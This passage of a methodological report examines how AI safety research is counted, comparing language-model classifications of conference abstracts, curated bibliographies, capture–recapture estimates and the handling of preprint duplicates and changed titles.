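### What the safety papers are about

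The two counts used nearly the same list of subfields. For each count, the table gives the number of papers in each subfield and the subfield's share of all safety papers.

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
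| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Safety of systems with several agents | 45 (2%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
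| Policy and governance | 26 (1%) | 21 (1%) |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrusted model could do) | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Strategy, model organisms, biological risk, AI welfare | 18 (0.8%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Harm evaluations and auditing | no such category | 104 (5%) |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming differ a lot between the columns, but together they make up 25% of the papers in each. The models seem to have classified the same share of papers as research on attacks but split them differently between the two categories. Small subfields are less stable. Dangerous capabilities, scheming, control and biological risk account for 101 papers in the first count and 28 in the second, although the second covers more conferences. The first count's extra year, 2026, may explain part of this difference, since it contributes 43% of that count's papers.

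In both counts, the work most closely tied to catastrophic risk is rare at conferences. Neither count includes preprints, company reports or blog posts, where much safety research appears, so the work's rarity at conferences doesn't mean that hardly anyone does it.

The mix of topics has also changed over time. Interpretability's share fell because other topics grew faster. Silva and Oduro's percentages imply that papers on interpretability and related work rose from about 19 in 2020 to over 400 in 2025, while papers on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from about six to nearly 800. In the three-conference count, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring started from almost nothing.

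The two counts differ on which subfield was largest in the early years. In the three-conference count, it was adversarial robustness from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's, interpretability and related work made up more than half of the safety papers in 2020. Silva and Oduro classified attacks on narrow vision models under reliability, which probably explains much of the difference, because most research on adversarial examples at the time concerned image classifiers. The two lists may therefore have shared few papers in those years, even though safety was below 1% of the total in both.

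### Why the matching totals are weak evidence

For 2025, the three-conference count gives a share of 6.1% and Silva and Oduro's gives 6.4%. The two counts have too much in common to be independent, so their close agreement supports each figure less than agreement between independent studies would.

The class definitions in the two counts overlap heavily. Both have a class for AI safety with the subtitle "frontier and misalignment", a class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, a class for ethics and fairness, and a class for everything else. All 17 subfields in the three-conference count also appear among Silva and Oduro's 19. Silva and Oduro write that they adapted their subfields from published research agendas and do not cite the other count, so it is unclear why the two are so similar.

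Both counts also relied on DeepSeek's Flash models and classified many of the same papers. Papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS make up 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, the two counts have exactly the same number of papers from these conferences.

The shared definitions are the most important of these overlaps. Gemma comes from a different company and mostly agreed with DeepSeek, so another family of models would probably have given a similar total under the same instructions. The close match shows that the method gives repeatable results, but not that people who define AI safety differently should accept the 6% figure.

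### Keywords first, then a model

Roytburg and Beck Miller wanted to know how often safety and ethics researchers work together, and found that over 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. They searched for papers using their safety and ethics keywords, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash screen the 11,831 matches in batches of eight, which left 6,442.

The prompt defined AI safety as the technical challenge of making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. The model was to reject papers that merely apply AI to another field, as well as datasets or surveys that make no new contribution to safety or ethics. If read strictly, the rule on datasets and surveys could exclude some safety benchmarks.

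The model gave each paper a category, but Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by the keywords for their main analysis. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and one that matched both lists counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Because "transparency" is on the ethics list, a paper on the inner workings of a language model could count as mixed just for using that word.

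The published version gives yearly totals for the two fields combined, which rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and fell to 1,275 in 2025. The 2025 total is lower only because Roytburg and Miller did not yet have that year's papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

Roytburg and Miller checked the model's judgment by reviewing 120 of its decisions themselves. The two human readers agreed on 111, and the model agreed with one of them on 109 and with the other on 113. They report a kappa of 0.925 for the human readers, but 111 out of 120 is 92.5%, so this appears to be raw agreement. If each reader accepted about half the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still very good. The test covers only papers that had matched a keyword, so it doesn't measure how many safety papers the keywords missed.

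### Two sets of labels for 4,317 papers

Silva and Oduro compared their first-stage labels with Roytburg and Miller's. Roytburg and Miller had kept 5,446 papers from conferences in both corpora, and Silva and Oduro were able to match 4,317 of them by title. Each row of the table covers the papers that Roytburg and Miller gave one label and shows how Silva and Oduro's screening classified them.

| Label in *Mind the Gap!* | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
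|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Both studies therefore count about 510 of the 1,882 papers as safety papers. Their disagreement over the roughly 580 papers (31%) under reliability is the easiest to explain. Only Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes that kind of work, so neither study misclassified these papers.

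The roughly 600 papers under general machine learning are harder to explain, because the second study found no focus on safety, ethics or reliability in them. Silva and Oduro suggest that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give the example of conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system avoids actions that its training data don't cover. That would make many of them false positives in the first study. Some could instead be papers on safe exploration that the second study wrongly rejected. Reading 100 of the 600 would show which explanation is more common.

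The ethics labels match far better, perhaps because ethics papers tend to name the people who might be harmed. The second study put 97% of the matched papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, under ethics or safety, but almost every paper there is about ethics, so a model that labelled every paper as ethics would have done nearly as well. At NeurIPS, where the model has to pick out a minority of papers, the figure was 37%.

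The released labels include "explainability", but Roytburg and Miller's published prompt allows only ethics, safety or neither. The labels therefore probably come from a different version of the prompt or from later processing, and anyone who wants to reproduce their count would need to know which.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) built their ethics collection from all 1,770 papers at the two largest AI ethics conferences, so they didn't have to judge abstracts. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to safety, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from selected laboratories and researchers. They found that the two collections overlap on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A classifier that must put each paper in one class will split papers on these subjects somewhat arbitrarily, whichever model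 it uses.

Broader definitions give larger shares. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* used OpenAI's o3-mini to find papers on "safety and reliability", a category that includes work on deployed products. After adjusting for each institution's share of the authors, the study counts 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Safety and reliability papers make up 17% of the company total and 12% of the university total. The higher figures of 20% and 14% come from dividing by totals that exclude the safety and reliability papers.

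Researchers can also group papers by topic without defining safety. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling* (2026) did this for more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences and found more than 200 papers a year on preference alignment by 2025. Whether those papers belong in a safety count still depends on what "alignment" means, and more accurate grouping won't settle that.

### Errors that agreement can't reveal

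Two models that agree on a label may both be wrong, especially if they follow the same instructions, because an unclear rule can cause the same error in both. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their human check can't detect such errors because it covered only disagreements.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which push labels in one direction. But when the papers being counted are rare, random errors also raise the total. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers are on safety and a model gets 1% of labels wrong at random. On average, it will miss 0.5 safety papers and wrongly include 9.5 others, for a count of 59. Silva and Oduro ran their models at a setting that makes the output partly random, so a second run would probably change some labels. Labeling each paper several times and taking the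 most common label would reduce this error.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labelling errors lead to false conclusions. The researchers had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Agreement between human readers on a task did not predict how often the models went wrong, so the high agreement between Roytburg and Miller's two readers is only modestly reassuring.

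Baumann and colleagues also found that errors mattered most when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance, and less when the effect was large. The rise in safety papers since 2020 is a large effect, but safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 1,282 papers to 1,213. A slightly stricter test of whether safety is a real aim of a paper, or a different rule on privacy, could reverse that order. The gap is wider without the ethics conferences, at 1,255 to 836.

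A random sample of papers labelled by people would give a direct estimate of the errors, but none of the three counts has a large enough sample. As with ETO's classifier, reading a sample of the marked papers would be a fairly easy way to check precision, but missed papers are harder to estimate. Silva and Oduro's first stage rejected 60,916 papers. If someone read 200 of these at random and found no safety papers, as many as 1.5% of the rejected papers could still be on safety, or about 900 missed papers compared with the 2,182 counted.

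Sampling the rejected papers unevenly would take less reading. The first stage recorded a confidence level for every paper, so readers could check many of the low-confidence rejections and only a few of the high-confidence ones, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This works well only if most wrong rejections have low confidence, so some of the high-confidence ones still need checking.

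### Changing models and missing text

Companies replace their models often, and a new model may classify different papers as safety research. Each of the three counts used one procedure for all its years, so model changes shouldn't distort the trend within a single release. Labelling the papers from 2027 with a newer model and adding them to an existing series would risk distorting the trend.

Cost can force researchers to change models partway through a project. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to read about 30% of the papers and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 to read the rest. The author switched after realising how many papers there were. If the models read the papers in date order, a difference in how they label papers could look like a change in the field. Having both models label the same few hundred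 papers from each year would show how large the difference is. This is easier with open models such as DeepSeek's, because researchers can keep copies after the company stops offering them.

None of the three counts used the full text of papers, so a method with an obvious use in safety may go uncounted if its authors mention that use only in the introduction. Roytburg and Miller also lacked abstracts for about 800 NeurIPS papers, or 5%, while Silva and Oduro dropped only 54 papers from their whole corpus because of missing abstracts.

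Silva and Oduro plan to reclassify a sample of papers from the full text. The three-conference count could do this sooner, since it has already retrieved the text of about 2,300 safety papers to look for affiliations. Reclassifying those papers would show how many still qualify when the model reads the full text. Finding safety papers that can't be identified from their abstracts would also require the full text of papers in the other classes.

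## Curated bibliographies and reading lists

Curated lists, whose entries people choose one by one, often include the blog posts and company reports that conference counts leave out. A curator who knows the field can also recognise a safety paper whose abstract doesn't mention safety, and can exclude a paper that uses safety terms but is about something else.

Curated lists have high precision almost by definition, because the curator's judgment is the inclusion rule. Their recall depends largely on how much time the curator has. A list is therefore good evidence that particular papers exist but poor evidence of how fast the field is growing. Lists also rarely show what share of AI papers and forum posts are about safety, because nobody has compiled a matching list of those that aren't.

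### The main lists

In 2018 Everitt, Lea and Hutter reviewed research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds humans in general intelligence. To give readers an accessible and current set of references, they listed the known problems and the work on each, and also covered forecasts and public policy. Their review describes the field at one point in time and gives no yearly counts.

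The forum author Larks reviewed each year's research from 2016 to 2021 for people deciding which safety organisations to fund, and compared each organisation's papers with its budget. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, which covers papers from 2016, judged how much each paper contributed to work on several problems and whether researchers unconcerned with safety would have written it anyway. Anyone who wants yearly totals from these reviews has to count the entries. The totals would understate growth, because the reviews include a smaller share of an organisation's papers as it publishes more. The 2021 review would include an organisation's only report, but it included just a sample of the many papers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

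Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* had a public spreadsheet of the papers it summarised. The newsletter mostly covered technical alignment, with some governance and AI capabilities, and Shah thought Larks's 2020 review showed how much work it didn't cover.

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) tried to include all the AI safety papers, books and reports produced from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least a partial focus on safety. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The database had about 930 items when it appeared, and around 360 of them were in this group. The other 570 or so were older works, blog posts and research from elsewhere, which Riedel and Deibel collected less systematically.

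The newest series is the annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety, which began in 2023. The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to the end of November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. It includes technical work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and excludes work on policy and misuse.

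To find candidates, Arb Research collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, every paper by about 120 safety researchers, every post on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment research) and several collections of links compiled by others. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links for relevance, and people made the final choice. The reviewers say the filter systematically left out some kinds of work. The list therefore shares some weaknesses of keyword searches and language-model counts, although the manual checks and additions partly correct for them.

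Those checks didn't catch everything. A reader noticed that three entries in one category had invented titles, although the links led to real work, and that a critique listed there didn't exist. Counting the 800 links also overstates the number of different papers, since the category for attacks on current models lists two works twice, perhaps because they exist in more than one version.

### Choosing a rule that fits the time available

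Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about transformative AI (TAI) had motivated it. The paper didn't have to mention TAI, because some researchers work in places where mentioning it would seem strange. But Riedel and Deibel excluded anything that somebody would probably have written without that concern. This rules out most research on adversarial examples, the subject that dominates Toner and Acharya's count.

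The rule partly reflects their limited time. In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel called the database a personal side project. He said that judging the importance of papers was too hard for the two of them, and that far too many papers were merely relevant to safety to include them all.

Motivation is hard to judge from outside, so a curator may rely on an organisation's reputation instead. One commenter pointed out that the database included AugMix, a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors, but left out another from the same year with the same first author. The missing paper had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. Riedel added it, along with papers by two other researchers, but expected to remove them all at the next review because their motivation seemed too near-term. He would also have dropped most of DeepMind's similar papers.

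Riedel and Deibel's search method also favoured organisations. They emailed safety organisations to ask what each had published, and searched the references of review articles. Papers by researchers without a safety organisation were more likely to be missing, because no organisation could report them.

Riedel and Deibel's library held more than 1,500 papers, including some they had labeled as excluded or ambiguous. Most curators don't keep a record of the papers they reject. The rejected papers are useful for testing a classifier because they show where the curators set the boundary for inclusion.

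The database's compilers required blog posts to have some notability in the community, a criterion they admitted was subjective. The database had 358 web items, 106 of them from the Alignment Forum. Another project, which included nearly every post on the forum, had 2,138 posts from it about 15 months later. Most of that twentyfold difference must come from the notability requirement.

### Papers and forum posts in one collection

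That project was the work of Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*. They collected alignment research in every form they could find:

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Summaries from the *Alignment Newsletter* | 420 |
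| Reports and papers not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |
| Total | 6,062 |

Only 12% of these items are arXiv papers, so a count restricted to arXiv would leave out most of the collection. But 6,062 is too high as a count of separate research works, partly because the collection can include both a paper and a newsletter summary of it. Kirchner and colleagues also selected whole blogs and included every post, including 278 from Qualia Computing, a blog mainly about consciousness. Most of the items they judged individually were arXiv papers.

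Kirchner and colleagues analyzed only articles from the Alignment Forum and arXiv. They found that the number of articles grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022, mostly after 2017, when it rose from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400. The forum opened in 2018, so some of the increase probably comes from researchers posting ideas that they would previously have shared by email or in private documents.

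A few prolific authors also have a large effect on the total. Stuart Armstrong wrote at least 239 (7%) of the 3,201 articles that Kirchner and colleagues sorted into subfields. The yearly count can change noticeably if one such author starts or stops posting.

To find the subfields, the researchers used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects got similar numbers. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. The k-means algorithm then divided the articles into five groups, and the researchers chose a name for each group after seeing who had written the most articles in it.

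| Group | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and stopping AI from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning |
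| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI |

The groups contain 356 more articles than the 707 papers and 2,138 posts combined, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain why. They acknowledge that they chose the number of groups partly by judgment; a different number would have produced different subfields.

Work on foundations, values and governance appeared mostly on the forum, while work on agents and tools appeared mostly on arXiv. This helps explain why theory is so rare in the conference counts. Alignment foundations make up 31% of the articles here. The nearest category in the two language-model counts of safety subfields, agent foundations, makes up only 1% to 2% of conference safety papers. The periods and definitions differ, and a forum post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that conference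 counts miss most theoretical work.

### A classifier trained on the curators' choices

The number of arXiv papers in Kirchner and colleagues' collection fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, because they had started from Riedel and Deibel's 2020 bibliography and extended it by hand. They trained a classifier to find the missing ones.

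A logistic regression model learned to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that they cited, using the 768 numbers for each paper. The model was trained on 80% of the papers and tested on the rest. It reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means that given one random paper from each set, it scores the alignment paper higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

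Kirchner and colleagues called this performance good, but it is moderate for a model used to decide which papers to count. The test was hard, though, because papers that alignment researchers cite are often about closely related subjects. The model easily rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics, but this shows only that it can recognise a very different field.

They then ran the model on all the papers in arXiv's cs.AI category and added those that scored above 75%. They chose this cut-off by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and reading some of the papers. This added 4,621 papers. If none of them was already in the collection, 87% of the arXiv papers in the enlarged version came from this step.

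With the new papers included, the arXiv count rose as quickly as the forum count. This supports Kirchner and colleagues' suspicion that the earlier fall came from an incomplete list rather than a decline in the field. The result is weaker evidence for the rate of growth, because they didn't measure precision or recall at the cut-off. If AI research grew but alignment research did not, the model would still wrongly accept more papers on other subjects each year.

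A classifier also learns the curators' biases. If they overlooked an alignment paper that one of their chosen papers cited, it became a negative example, and the model would learn to reject similar papers. If the curators knew the forum's theorists well but few academics who worked on robust control, the model would find more papers like the theorists' but miss many of the academics', however many papers it searched.

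The test can't reveal this problem, because the test labels come from the same curators. It penalises the model for recognising an alignment paper that the curators missed. The high acceptance of Alignment Forum posts isn't independent confirmation either, since the forum belongs to the same research community. A better test would use papers chosen by someone from another part of the field.

The search was also limited to cs.AI, so it would have missed alignment papers listed only under machine learning or language processing. Kirchner and colleagues, whose own paper is listed mainly under cs.CY (computers and society), said that cs.AI contained most alignment papers on arXiv. That may have been true of the papers they already knew.

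### Estimating what two lists both miss

Researchers can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many papers are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list has 300 papers, another has 400, and 120 papers are on both. The second list contains 120 of the first list's 300 papers, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the relevant papers, its 400 papers imply a total of 1,000:

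estimated total = papers on list A × papers on list B ÷ papers on both

300 × 400 ÷ 120 = 1,000

Together the lists contain 580 different papers, so about 420 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 880 to 1,110, and the range widens quickly as the overlap between the lists shrinks.

The method assumes that the curators used the same definition and that being on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to be on the other. Copying breaks the second assumption. If the second curator reads the first list and adds 90 of the papers missing from their own, the second list grows to 490 papers and the overlap to 210. The estimate then falls to 300 × 490 ÷ 210 = 700, although the true total is 1,000. If the second curator copies every missing paper, the estimate is 580, which is the number of distinct papers on the two lists, so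 together they appear complete.

Compilers of AI safety lists borrow heavily from one another. The sources Riedel and Deibel named include the reviews by Larks, the *Alignment Newsletter*, a resource list by Victoria Krakovna, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter's review. Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography and added papers from Larks, Krakovna and the newsletter. A large overlap between any two of these lists would therefore be weak evidence that either is complete.

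Even curators who never copy tend to find the same famous papers, which also makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if one curator favours academic papers and the other favours forum posts, because their lists will overlap less than two random selections would. Missed matches also raise it. If a program misses 20 of the 120 shared papers because their titles changed between versions, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,200.

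Comparing a hand-made list with a count made by another method would be more promising. A researcher could take the 2025 shallow review's entries from that year's ICML and check how many a language model marked as safety papers when it classified every ICML abstract. Both lists would cover the same conference and year, and neither would be drawn from the other. They wouldn't be fully independent, because both methods are likely to miss papers whose abstracts don't sound like safety research. The researcher would also have to remove papers that fit only one of the two definitions.

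### Trends that follow the curator's effort

A list may stop growing because its curator ran out of time. The annual charity review reported in 2021 that the amount of work to cover had grown while the time available had shrunk, and its author was looking for a research assistant. A reader asked Riedel and Deibel whether they would update their database and got no answer. Someone who plotted papers by year from an abandoned list could easily mistake the end of updates for a decline in publication.

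Riedel and Deibel came across a puzzling fall in their own figures, which they published in December 2020. Its size depends on which items one counts:

| Technical safety research in the database | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all sources | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers and web posts from all sources | 125 | 161 | +29% |

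By subtraction, papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, a move towards blog posts and missing papers as explanations for the fall in 2020. Papers could be missing because organisations often hadn't yet heard about their researchers' newest papers, and review articles can't cite papers that appear after them. But these delays should also have affected research on governance and strategy, which didn't fall. Riedel and Deibel left the question open and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the data. The three-conference count, which applies one rule to every year, covers far less of the field but shows no fall in 2020.

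Delays in finding papers can make a steady field seem to shrink. Suppose researchers publish 100 relevant papers every year, and a curator finds 50 of them in the same year, 20 more the next year and 10 the year after. After three years, the list contains 80 papers from the first year, 70 from the second and 50 from the third. After a fourth year, the count for the second year rises to 80 and the count for the third to 70, so the apparent decline starts a year later.

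A curator can correct for this by recording when each paper was added to the list. A fair comparison counts each year's papers after the same amount of time, such as the 2019 papers on the list at the end of 2019 and the 2020 papers on it at the end of 2020. Zotero, the reference software that Riedel and Deibel used, stores the date of each addition automatically. Copies of the list saved each year would also work. Neither method corrects for a curator searching much harder in one year than in another.

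The shallow reviews show how much search effort can affect the length of a list. They had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributed the latest increase to both growth in the field and a harder search. The same post estimates the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, the effort that found 300 links in 2024 would have found about 360 in 2025, so the other 440 would come from the harder search. If output doubled instead, as the number of safety papers did in the three-conference count, the same effort would have found about 600, leaving 200 from the harder search.

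Nobody can tell from the totals which is closer. Arb Research could find out by taking a random sample of its 2025 links and checking which ones the 2024 methods would have found. It could also apply the 2025 methods to papers from 2024, which would give the series two years of counts made with roughly the same effort.

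## Preprints, conference versions and the date a paper is given

Many AI safety papers appear first as a preprint and later at a conference or in a journal. Depending on how researchers handle these versions, they may count such a paper once, twice or not at all, and may assign it to the year of either version.

### One paper in several counts

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* is a convenient example. It appeared as a preprint in 2025. Silva and Oduro cite a later version, which came out in July 2026 in the proceedings of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). That version has its own DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. If the inclusion rule accepts the paper, different counts would treat it as follows:

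| Type of count | Record it uses | Year |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv search by date of first submission | Preprint | 2025 |
| arXiv search by date of latest revision | Preprint | 2025, or later if revised |
| Search of an index without preprints | Proceedings | 2026 |
| ETO, if it merges the records | Both, as one article | 2025 |
| ETO, if it fails to merge them | Both, separately | 2025 and 2026 |
| Language-model counts of large conferences | Neither | None |

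The language-model counts would miss the paper because they don't cover IASEAI. They would include a 2024 workshop paper only if it later appeared in the main track of a conference they cover, and they would list it under the year of that conference.

A single arXiv record can have two dates. Silva and Oduro's reference list gives 2022 for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, but its arXiv number shows that arXiv first announced the paper in September 2021. The later date probably refers to a revised version. According to arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper gets its number in the month of its first announcement, and arXiv can't back-date the number. Moderation can delay an announcement, so a paper submitted in late December may have a January number. Counting by arXiv number will therefore give slightly different yearly totals from counting by submission date.

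### How ETO merges records

ETO's corpus combines five sources, so the same article often arrives several times. Before comparing records, ETO removes accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts. It also sets aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI occurs more than ten times, because these tend to be short or generic records that cause false matches. It then treats two records as the same article if any of these conditions holds:

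- At least two of the following match: title, abstract, references and DOI.
- One of those four matches, and so does either the year or the authors' surnames.
- The combined title and abstract are nearly identical, and the year is the same.

For the third condition, ETO turns each text into a short code called a simhash, which changes only slightly when the text does. The two codes may differ in at most two places.

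The table shows how these rules apply to a preprint and its published version, assuming that their DOIs and reference lists differ. They are likely to differ if the publisher assigns a new DOI and the authors add references during review.

| What else changed | Both versions in one year | Versions in different years |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Merged | Merged |
| Title | Merged | Merged |
| Abstract and list of authors | Merged | Separate |
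| Title and a few words of the abstract | Possibly merged | Separate |
| Title and most of the abstract | Separate | Separate |

The rules work less well for versions from different years, which matter most for measuring growth. Nearly identical text can't be used to match these versions, because that condition requires the same year. ETO says that it is less likely to merge records with missing fields, and across all subjects, 51% of the articles in its corpus have no abstract and 21% have no authors. It may also fail to match an article whose title is in English in one source and in Chinese in another.

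ETO can also merge different papers. It removes numbers from titles, so *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* have the same title after processing. Their years differ, so ETO would keep them separate unless something else matched, such as the authors' surnames. But if two teams evaluated successive versions of a chatbot in the same year, and their titles differed only in the version number, ETO would treat the two papers as one.

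ETO chose its rules by testing several variants on pairs of records that people had labelled as duplicates or as different articles. Its documentation doesn't give the error rates from these tests.

A merged article gets the earliest year in its records but the title and abstract of the most recently published version. Suppose the abstract of a 2022 preprint lacks the word "alignment", but the abstract of the version published in 2024 includes it. ETO's classifier would classify the paper by its 2024 wording and could add a safety paper to the total for 2022. Errors of this kind raise the counts for earlier years and make growth look slower.

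### What duplicates do to growth

Suppose researchers write 100 safety papers in one year and 200 in the next, and post all of them as preprints straight away. Half of the first year's papers also appear at a conference in the second year.

| Method | Year one | Year two | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge records and use the earliest date | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Count every record | 100 | 250 | 2.5 times |
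| Merge records and use the latest date | 50 | 250 | 5 times |

Using the latest date causes a bigger error than leaving the duplicates in, because it takes 50 papers out of the first year as well as adding them to the second.

The 2.5-fold rise occurs only because the first year has no conference versions of older papers. If researchers had written 50 papers the year before, and half of them had appeared at a conference in year one, the unmerged counts would be 125 and 250, which gives the correct twofold growth. Duplicates make every total too high, but they distort growth only if their share of the records changes.

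That share has probably risen in computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) compared arXiv with DBLP, a bibliography of computer science publications. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold, while formal publications doubled. The share of publishing authors with a linked arXiv preprint rose by 25 percentage points, so more papers are likely to have two records. If duplicates added 10% to an early year's total and 40% to a later one's, a doubling from 100 to 200 papers would be counted as a rise from 110 to 280 records, or about 2.5 times.

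Searching only arXiv avoids most duplicates, but the count can rise without any increase in research, because safety papers that would once have appeared only at a conference now often appear on arXiv too. Dividing by all computer science papers on arXiv corrects for this only if safety researchers took up preprints at the same pace as other computer scientists.

A researcher could instead avoid duplicates by counting only preprints that have a published version. In the example, if the researcher counts soon after the second year ends, 50 of the first year's papers qualify, but perhaps only 20 of the second year's do, because most are still under review. The count would fall by 60% even though the field had doubled.

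The same problem affects estimates of how many preprints reach a journal. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) matched preprints from 2023 to 2025 to journal articles by title. It found published versions for 47% of biology preprints and 17% of social science preprints, but notes both figures are probably too low. Many preprints from 2025 were still under review, and authors often change titles during revision.

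Merging different papers by mistake also makes growth look slower. The number of pairs that could be confused rises roughly with the square of the number of papers, from 4,950 pairs among 100 papers to 19,900 among 200. A matching rule that wrongly merges very few papers in a small field may therefore wrongly merge many in a large one.

*PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025), which links biology preprints to journal articles, puts uncertain matches in a "Gray Zone" rather than deciding whether they are the same paper. Researchers counting safety papers could do the same and report two totals, one counting each uncertain pair as one paper and the other counting it as two.

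### How often titles change

The best evidence on computer science comes from *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023). In 2019, they searched for published versions of 141,961 computer science preprints first posted to arXiv between 2008 and 2017, so every preprint had at least 18 months to go through review.

| What they found | Share of preprints |
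|---|---|
| Published under the same title | 65.7% |
| Published under a different title | 11.4% |
| No published version found | 22.9% |

About one in seven of the published papers had changed its title. One paper on cancer scans had a different title in each of its four arXiv versions, and the last, *Reducing the Model Variance of Rectal Cancer Segmentation Network*, shared few words with the first.

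arXiv's own records are a poor guide to publication. Only 28.7% of the preprints had a DOI or a place of publication in their arXiv record, so a researcher who relied on those fields would have missed more than 60% of the published papers.

The 11.4% is uncertain. To find retitled papers, Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare titles, and accepted a match only if the preprint's first author was also an author of the published paper. On their test pairs, the method had an accuracy of 78% and an F1 of 0.72. It could not make false matches in this test, because the pairs of different papers had no authors in common. If half of the test pairs were true matches, these figures suggest that the method found only about 56% of them.

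If the method missed as many retitled papers in the full sample, the real share would be closer to 20% than 11%. But the method may also have mistaken some papers for later versions of other work by the same author, which would make 11.4% too high, and the test couldn't detect that kind of error.

Titles can also change in the few months between submission to a conference and the final version. In the three-conference count, the researchers left 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 out of the analysis of authors' organisations. These were ICML papers whose titles had changed so much that the researchers couldn't retrieve the full text. They make up 4.5% of the year's safety papers, and the rate for ICML alone must be higher, since the 999 include papers from ICLR. The yearly totals still include the 45 papers, because the language model needed only their titles and abstracts.

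When Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*, they could match only 79.3% of the earlier study's papers from conferences that both studies covered. A match required the same conference and year, and the same title apart from formatting. Changed titles probably explain only part of the remaining 20.7%, because Silva and Oduro's corpus leaves out some conference tracks.

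Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a count that merges records by title alone leaves about 11 duplicates for every 100 preprints, or perhaps 20 if their method missed many retitled papers. ETO's rules should leave fewer, because they also compare abstracts and references. An error of this size matters for a growth rate over a year or two, but is small compared with the severalfold differences between counts that use broad and narrow definitions of safety.

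### Publication delays

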